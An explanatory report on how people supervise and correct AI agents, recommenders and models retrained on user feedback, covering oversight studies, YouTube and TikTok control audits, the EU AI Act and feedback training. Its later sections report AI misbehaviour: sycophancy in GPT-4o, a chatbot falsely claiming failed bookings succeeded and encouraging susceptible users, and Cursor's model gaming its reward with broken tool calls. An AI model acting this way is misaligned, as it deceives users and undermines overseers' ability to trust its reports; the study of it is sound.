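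An alternative explanation is that people stop paying attention. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests this, as does the finding that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. In a heading about the February data, the technology news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

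Even the rise from 5% to 9% might not reflect closer supervision. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Counting only interruptions makes the second user look more active. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten.

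People who interrupt an agent equally often can differ in how well they supervise it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 turns go wrong, and two people each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9%. One stops 40 of the bad turns and is supervising effectively. The other stops only 5, about as many as someone interrupting at random would.

A better study would follow the same people from their first sessions. It would plant harmless copies of real mistakes, including some that produce no error message, and record how many of these mistakes people stop and how quickly. If people are becoming more skilled, they should catch more mistakes and do so earlier. If they are becoming less attentive, they should miss more of the mistakes that produce no error message and interrupt mainly after something has visibly failed.

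### Going back, and checking the result

A user may not interrupt an agent until several steps after it made a mistake. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. AGDebugger lets developers do this with teams of agents. It saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue, while keeping the original run for comparison (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025).

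The tool cannot undo an agent's effects on the outside world. It returns a web browser to the saved address and scroll position, but not to the exact state of the page, and it cannot reset the website's records. If an agent has paid for a hotel room, rewinding to the message before the payment won't refund the money, and the agent might book a second room.

Finding the message to change is also slow. A single task can produce 50 to 100 messages or more. Six people with backgrounds in computer science spent an average of about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. In a second test, eight other people received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. All eight had experience with language models, so most users would probably find it harder.

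A rerun can also succeed by luck, since the agents may behave differently the second time even without an edit. To find out whether the edit helped, the developer would need to rerun the original version several times as well.

Reviewing the finished work requires no attention while the agent is running, but some people do it much more carefully than others. One participant in the Magentic-UI study read the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at the results. Several looked closely only when something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and accepted the result. That is sensible for recipes, but the same habit would be harmful with a list of patients to contact.

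### One person, dozens of agents

People now commonly direct dozens of agents at once, which leaves little time for each. If 30 agents each take one action a minute and a careful check takes 20 seconds, checking every action would take ten minutes for each minute the agents work. The person would have to slow the agents down or stop checking every action carefully.

Asking only about irreversible actions makes the load manageable. Anthropic used Claude to estimate, from limited context, that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the 30 agents would produce about 14 such actions an hour, and spending two minutes on each would take just under half the person's time. The share depends on the job, and an agent that answers customers' emails takes irreversible actions all day.

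Approving plans is also less work than approving actions, since 30 new tasks produce 30 plans but may involve thousands of actions. People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. But rejecting a plan does not necessarily improve it, as the alarm task showed.

Watching for mistakes does not scale any better than approving actions, because someone following one of 30 agents cannot see what the other 29 are doing. The 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study ran only three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Most found the red dot that marked a task needing input clear enough, but two struggled to work out what an agent had done in their absence, and two suggested adding a summary of each task's status. The study collected opinions and observations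 and did not measure how many errors people missed, so it provides little evidence about supervising 30 agents.

A person supervising many agents has to decide which ones to look at. Running time is one clue that is easy to measure. On a set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's failed runs took a median of 237 seconds, compared with 114 for successful ones. An alert for unusually long runs would find some stuck agents, but it would miss an agent that quickly books the wrong hotel.

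Reviewing a random sample of finished tasks can reveal errors that triggered no alert, if the reviewer recognises them. As when testing a correction, finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that errors are rare.

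## Correcting systems that serve many people

A person with 30 agents can still decide what all of them should do, but a YouTube viewer can't do the same with the site's recommender, the program that chooses which videos to show. A viewer who rejects a horror clip can at most change their own recommendations, and can't look at anyone else's to see whether the problem is widespread. Other viewers want more horror clips, so no single setting suits everyone. The operator also has its own goals, such as keeping people watching.

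These conditions make it hard to tell whether a correction worked. A user can't remove the click and rerun last week's recommendations to see what would have been different. Researchers address this with audits that compare what a system shows to many people, or to accounts whose behavior the researchers control.

### YouTube's buttons, tested by volunteers

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested four controls that YouTube offered against unwanted videos: "Don't recommend channel", "Remove from watch history", "Dislike" and "Not interested". Volunteers installed a Mozilla browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations. The extension randomly assigned them to six groups. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, and in a control group it sent nothing. The sixth group did not see the button, so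 that the researchers could measure how much feedback people give without it.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, an average of about five each, so the evidence on the controls comes from roughly a quarter of the volunteers.

To identify bad recommendations, the researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They counted a recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. For example, someone rejected a list of frightening endings to horror films and later got a list of frightening opening scenes. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements rated the rest of the 163 million pairs.

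Among the hand-judged pairs, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the control group. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

These percentages compare the controls with one another, but they don't show how many bad videos a typical viewer sees. The assistants mostly judged pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, and rated 22% of them bad. Across all pairs, the model's estimate of the control group's bad rate was only about 2.3%.

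"Don't recommend channel" also mostly worked as its name suggests. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that the rejected channel accounted for about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% with this option. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because people went back and watched the channel, but the researchers doubt that this explains them all.

A more convenient button may also get people to give more feedback. Volunteers who saw "Stop Recommending" gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who didn't, but people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant (50 against 23) when the researchers excluded everyone with more than 50 submissions. Because that exclusion selects people by the behaviour being studied, the effect of convenience is plausible but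 not established.

### What does "not interested" cover?

YouTube rejected the findings. Its spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She said the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

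The dispute is about how much a correction should cover. Someone who rejects a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau may object to that clip, its presenter, the channel or the politics. Mozilla cited a later clip by the same presenter on a different subject as an example of a bad recommendation. A person who disliked only the first clip would disagree. Mozilla concedes that one click perhaps should not suppress a topic permanently.

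YouTube's objection weakens the claim that the controls failed, since YouTube may never have designed them to do what Mozilla tested. It weakens the comparison between controls less, because the researchers applied the same definition of similarity to every group and assigned people to groups at random. If "Not interested" applies to only one video, the button should make that clear, or people will keep expecting it to do more.

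### Why people may not notice a real effect

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had installed the extension. *'Nothing changed'* reports that, of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% saw no effect on their recommendations, 27.6% saw a change and 23.0% described a mixed result. These people chose to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they probably had more complaints than most viewers.

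Mozilla wrote in its public summary, *Does this button work?*, that people who felt the controls changed nothing were "right". In its own experiment, however, all four controls had some effect.

A small effect would be almost impossible for one person to see. Suppose someone rejects a video, and 2.3% of their later recommendations would normally resemble it. If "Not interested" prevents 11% of these, the rate falls to about 2.05%. By the formula used earlier for the bank's chatbot, the viewer would need about 52,000 recommendations with the control and another 52,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average volunteer saw about 25,000 during the whole study. Even a 43% reduction would take about 2,800 of each, and nobody counts. (The calculation applies percentages from the hand-judged pairs to the overall rate, so it is only a rough guide.)

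People's impressions of how the effect changed over time are doubtful for the same reason. Of those with mixed experiences, 23.7% said unwanted videos disappeared and then gradually returned. But the experiment found no significant change in the controls' effectiveness between the first week and more than four weeks later. Similar videos generally became rarer over time, perhaps because YouTube's profile of a person's interests fades. Some people may well have seen unwanted videos return, but this wasn't the usual pattern.

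### Simulated users who never give up

Mozilla's data are now more than four years old, and YouTube may have changed its recommender many times since. Another audit from the same period, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), found very different results for the same buttons. It used 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as right-wing politics, and then tried one strategy 40 times to remove such videos from its recommendations. The researchers checked the top ten recommendations before and after.

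| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike (a video already watched) | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" ranked first in the audit that used automated accounts and last in Mozilla's, probably partly because the automated accounts were more persistent. They clicked it whenever the topic appeared on their homepage, up to 40 times, and never watched videos on the topic again. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos on any subject and otherwise used YouTube as they liked.

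The audits also measured different things. After the accounts clicked "Don't recommend channel", videos from the rejected channels almost disappeared, but other channels on the same topic still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage. "Not interested" also reduced videos from those other channels, which improves its result in an audit that measures a whole topic.

The 88% is probably less exact than it looks, because each combination of topic and strategy had only five accounts and 50 recommendations. It also applies only to the homepage. None of the strategies significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video, where YouTube can also use the current video to judge what might interest the viewer.

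In a survey that accompanied the audit, 44% of respondents did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested" (4.10 compared with 3.42 out of 5), perhaps because it is easy to see that a channel has gone.

In a more recent audit of TikTok's main feed, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's history to new accounts. They recorded the data that the original account's app had sent to TikTok about the videos it watched, then sent the same data from the new accounts. Because the copies shared the same history, later differences between them came from what each one did next, apart from some randomness in the feed.

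In the first test, all the copied accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. When the accounts kept watching them, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos. When they skipped cooking videos, the share was 16%, and when they marked them "Not interested", it was 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history. The researchers then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of them, marking videos reduced the topic's share significantly more than skipping did, and in the other five the difference was not significant.

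Some of the accounts then stopped objecting and watched the videos again. Their feeds went on to contain significantly more of the topic than the feeds of accounts that kept objecting. This happened in 11 of 15 experiments where accounts had objected by skipping videos, and in 5 of 15 where they had used "Not interested".

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A recommender could reasonably treat renewed watching as a change of mind, but that would be wrong for someone trying to give up gambling. That person has stated a preference about their future behaviour, and a feed that learns mainly from watching will replace it with whatever they watch in a weak moment. An operator that profits from watching has little reason to prevent this. TikTok also has keyword filters, whose effects might last longer, but the audit did not test them.

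Both audits show how much a control can change for a perfectly consistent user with one complaint. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that real people are less persistent and have more varied interests, and that even a statistically significant change may fall short of what people expect. The smaller effects Mozilla found may be closer to what people would see in ordinary use.

### Asking for a different feed in words

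Newer controls let people describe what they want instead of rejecting videos one at a time. *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (Meta, February 2026) announced a way to adjust the feed on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the request lasts three days. Because the post is public, a user who asks for fewer posts about gambling also reveals that preference to other people.

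A private version followed in June. *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian survey of these features, reports that people can make a request last one, three or seven days. It also describes Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics behind their recommendations and lets them change the list. Instagram introduced it for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026.

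A request for more basketball during a final should expire soon, but a recovering gambler's request for fewer posts about betting should last longer. The same distinction applies to an agent's permissions and prohibitions.

The operator also decides what people may ask for, so a control can work perfectly and still cover only the choices that suit the company. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, notes that the new controls don't help people who want to see more from accounts they follow. Instagram tested further options later that month, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, observed that they still left out some of users' biggest requests.

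No one seems to have independently audited these plain-language controls yet. The copying method from the TikTok study would suit them well. A researcher could give two accounts the same history, enter a request in one, and compare the feeds while the request is active and after it expires.

The available measurements come from research prototypes on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people described the feed they wanted and also took part in an interview designed to find gaps and difficult cases in their description. They significantly preferred the feeds built from the interviews. Structured questions brought the same benefit to website specifications, but here real people judged the result. Their preference doesn't establish that the chosen feeds followed their instructions more closely.

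*PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of a system with several kinds of control. People used quick reactions to steer while browsing, and written rules when they wanted to think about their preferences. Once their preferences had built up over time, people needed ways to inspect and repair them. More powerful controls did not always take more effort. The effort depended largely on whether people could understand what the system had recorded and check what it did.

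### Controls that do nothing

If people cannot check whether a control works, they may feel that it does even when it doesn't. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (not the Vaccaro of the two meta-analyses) gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were. Satisfaction with the feed rose by about one point on a 7-point scale even when the slider only shuffled the posts.

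The result became a standard warning against judging controls by user satisfaction, but a larger experiment has since found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, (2025) randomly assigned 762 US adults to feeds with a working slider, a fake one, another button or no control. They estimated the gain in satisfaction at about 0.13 points on the same scale, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found only a small effect.

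One reason is that most people ignored the slider. Only 28% of those with the fake one used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of reporting a strong feeling of control rose from 8% to 12%. The estimate for the working slider was slightly lower, but far too uncertain to show which was higher. People chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers' adjustments missed.

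The new experiment may also understate what happens in daily life, because people browsed for only 60 seconds and, in the main experiment, the feeds were not their own. But research outside HCI also gives reason to be cautious about the original result. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a better outcome unless it improved their chances.

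So fake controls probably fool fewer people, and by less, than the 2018 study suggested. People's sense of control is still a poor measure of their actual control. Some people with the fake slider felt in control of a feed they could not direct, and many people in Mozilla's survey felt powerless although the experiment found that the buttons had an effect. The survey can't show whether people with working buttons felt more in control than the control group, whose button did nothing, because people took it when they installed the extension and answered about their earlier experiences.

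### Users who search for errors together

In Mozilla's audit, the researchers chose the question and volunteers supplied data. In other audits, users decide what to look for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Hong Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes how people notice a problem in ordinary use, discuss it and test it together, often without any researchers.

Twitter's photo previews are the clearest case of users' tests changing a product. In 2020, users suspected that the automatic cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which the preview kept. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before releasing it and found none. After the complaints, its researchers tested the tool again and found that it departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. In 2021, Twitter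 began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones.

This worked partly because anyone could see the fault and repeat the test in a minute, and because Twitter could remove the cropping at little cost to its business. A user who suspects that YouTube recommends too many conspiracy videos has neither advantage.

*End-User Audits* (Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that helps one person examine a system on a larger scale. It works on a model that rates how toxic online comments are. The user rates a small number of comments. IndieLabel then compares these ratings with those of the people who labelled the training data to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It shows where these predictions differ most from the model's scores, and the user checks examples and writes a report.

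Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already documented and some that had received little attention. The model missed veiled hate that reinforced stigma, and it flagged slurs that had been reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. Experts could have tested for these problems only if someone had thought of them first.

The predictions depend on finding labellers who resemble the user, so they may be poor for people from groups that few labellers belonged to. Yet the errors that affect these people may be the ones experts are most likely to miss. A disagreement also isn't always an error in the model, since two users can object to the same score for opposite reasons. The operator then has to choose between them or give each a different threshold.

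WeAudit (Deng et al., 2025) puts more emphasis on collaboration and on reports that developers can use. People compare an image generator's outputs for different prompts, see what others have found, and describe the harm in a structured form. These reports address a problem with ordinary complaints, which are hard to investigate without the prompt or a comparison. Deng and colleagues tested WeAudit with users over three weeks and discussed the reports with industry practitioners.

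Neither the IndieLabel study nor the WeAudit study tracked whether users' reports led to changes in the system. The studies are good evidence that users can find and explain failures, but weak evidence that operators will repair them. A useful follow-up would record which reports the operator accepted, what it changed, and whether the same users still found the failure after the change.

### Appealing a decision

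Unlike feeds, which choose content for people, some systems make decisions about people, such as removing a post or turning down a loan. People affected by these decisions usually want a different outcome, not a setting to adjust. Researchers call systems that people can challenge "contestable AI".

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) collects proposals from this literature, including explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. People should be able to challenge a system's design and purpose as well as its individual decisions.

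An appeal form alone may achieve little. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and two colleagues published an online experiment that compared several ways to appeal social-media moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeal options made participants consider the process fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to dispute the rules or the use of automation, neither of which a reviewer checking one post can change.

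Appeals can change decisions. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, reported that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of treatment requests in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. The figures do not separate automated decisions from human ones, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

At these rates, about 117 of every 1,000 denials led to an appeal. The insurers reversed 96 and upheld 21, and nobody reconsidered the other 883. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 82% reversal rate does not mean that 82% of all denials were wrong. The low appeal rate also doesn't show that the remaining decisions were right, because some people don't know that they can appeal or are too ill to try. Reviewing a random sample of the 883 would give a much better estimate of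 how many were wrong.

Each reversal also corrects only one case. If the same rule denies the next patient's treatment, that patient has to appeal too. An operator could instead look for similar decisions and reopen them without waiting for an appeal.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on correcting such decisions. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, but not ordinary video and social-media recommenders. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling.

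Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 gives none of these powers to a rejected applicant. It also doesn't guarantee that the overseer will notice an error, the step at which people most often failed in the experiments on overreliance.

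Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions from the organisation that used an AI system to make them. The right covers decisions based on most kinds of listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. This may help someone prepare an appeal, but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to reconsider the outcome.

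The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for systems built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

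Article 14 follows the new dates, but it is less clear whether Article 86 does. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which include Article 14. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so on a literal reading it may have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Someone refused a bank loan today may therefore not be able to rely on Article 86.

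## Retraining a model on everyday user feedback

A developer can collect reactions from many users and retrain the model on them. The new weights change the answers everyone gets, including people who never gave feedback. By contrast, an appeal changes one decision, and blocking a channel changes one person's recommendations.

Feedback can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit in what people do next, such as rephrasing the request, correcting the answer, deleting the generated code, or leaving. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, people tried again and gave some feedback, and in another 4.8% they repeated the request without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

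### Turning reactions into training data

Ratings fit easily into the standard training recipe, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in place of paid annotators' judgements.

A follow-up message contains more information, because it often indicates what was wrong. Jin and colleagues have a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They compare how probable the model finds each token of its answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

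$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y the answer, y_i its i-th token and o the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants only "yes" or "no", gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma from 0.8 to 0.1 (invented numbers), A is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". When the next message changes the subject, A stays close to zero and training barely changes the model.

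Abandoned chats are harder to interpret, since the person may have found what they needed or given up. It may be safest not to train on them.

Many corrections also shouldn't apply to everyone. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has told the system about their own diet. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort critical feedback from real conversations. The model labeled only 47.9% of it as feedback that should affect future users with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these labels. Training on all the feedback would therefore spread many personal preferences to people who don't share them.

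A developer could instead train a separate copy for each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the retrained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When they reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model adapted again. The same language model simulated the user and judged the answers, so the test is weak evidence of how well this would work for a real person.

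### When ratings outweigh accuracy

Suppose a developer adds user ratings, with weight w, to a main reward whose weight is 1. An accurate answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on ratings. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the flattering answer when

$$0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > \frac{0.8-0.6}{0.9-0.5} = 0.5$$

At w = 0.3, the accurate answer still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. But if the developer adds a second signal that scores the two answers the same way, also with a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10, even though each signal would have looked harmless when tested alone.

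### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reported a failure of this kind after it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

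OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

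OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings to measure their effect. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

OpenAI's results from testing before release had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, seemed to like it. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a form of the approval that the update had been trained to win, so a more flattering model would tend to do well.

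Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It kept the ratings, which it still described as often useful.

### Training on hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to user approval, measured by the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. A reward model learned from a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so these weights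 can't be compared directly with those in the invented example. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell considerably, and safety scores fell too. The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that gave hearts more weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to people who were still talking. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one.

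The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but Meta randomised users, who may each have sent many prompts. The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. This correlation is some evidence that users were satisfied, but it does not show that the answers were good. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

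### Feedback from people who cannot see the outcome

An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour, though only with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

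In another experiment, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% did so, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by descriptions of their character in the conversation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the retrained chatbot and the original model, presumably because the tests contained no such users.

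The researchers concede that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, but argue that a small susceptible minority is enough to produce harmful behaviour. They also found harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Later studies of real products and simulated shoppers have not repeated the 2% experiment, but they have found related failures.

Retraining a model on user feedback can ruin it if even a few polite messages are mistaken for approval. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a very small model that shopped for simulated customers. A separate program classified the customers' reactions, and the model was retrained every night on the attempts they seemed to approve of. In three of five runs, the program misclassified one to three messages like "thank you so much for trying" as approval on the first night. By the next day, the model in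 those runs had almost stopped buying anything, and it never recovered.

An improved reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this reader, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by a model trained on the true results. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although the lessons contained few mistakes. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons.

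In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the change they wanted. The improved reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Interpreting reactions more accurately cannot fix this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. These models were tiny, and larger ones may be less fragile.

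Real users can expose some failures quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the developers of the coding tool Cursor retrain its model on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the training data left out replies in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

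Williams and colleagues saw a similar evasion. When they filtered out conversations in which the chatbot lied about bookings, it learned to talk people out of booking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating by a model is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. The argument is convincing for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for flattering advice, which may please the user for months.

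### Do models improve on independent tests?

Cursor's A/B test found that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both measures are close to what the training rewards. A model trained for user approval should get more of it, so tests that use a different signal provide better evidence.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained smaller models on new answers to requests that had led to user complaints, and got mixed results on independent benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new answers, either with or without seeing the complaint. The researchers used complaints because praise was a poor guide in one of their two collections of chats, where much of it came from people encouraging a model to break its safety rules.

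On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, seeing the complaint helped in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it hurt in all four, in one case cutting the score from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training may teach a model to guess at what users want but haven't said, which is a disadvantage when the request is already clear.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that AI judges undervalue feedback. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions, so they knew what needed fixing, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. When only the version written with feedback fixed the error, a stronger AI judge preferred that version in just 55% of cases for Gemini and 81% for Qwen.

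Feedback also increased the share of complaints from real conversations that were fixed, from 70% to 89% in one comparison and from 26% to 53% in another. That result is less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The experiments revised individual answers rather than retraining a model. They show that feedback contains useful information, but a retrained model might still apply it in the wrong places.

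The best evidence for retraining comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who retrained models on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat quality but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. When they retrained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and its score on those hard questions fell slightly.

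Jin and colleagues report much larger gains, but users' comments may account for little of them. Training on rewrites guided by feedback raised a model's score on the same chat test from 20.9 to 35.2, while training on rewrites made without the feedback raised it to 34.7. The feedback mattered more in a test of how well answers suited particular users, where the model scored 52.0 with it and 46.3 without it. When the rewrites were not filtered for quality, the average gain on standard tests was 3.3 points instead of 17.7.

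### Who is missing from the feedback

Users gave hearts to about one in a thousand of Meta's replies, and the hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users who get a correct answer to a factual question, such as one about parking rules, probably leave without reacting.

When some groups of users leave ratings more often than others, a minority preference can look like the majority's. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users like flattering answers and 900 prefer accurate ones. If 20% of the first group leave ratings but only 1% of the second do, the developer hears from 20 people who like flattery and 9 who don't. Flattery then appears to have 69% support, although only 10% of users like it.

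A developer who knew these response rates could count each rating from the first group 5 times and each from the second 100 times to restore the true proportions. But the ratings of nine people would then represent 900, and those nine may not be typical. Collecting feedback from more people is safer. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10 users.

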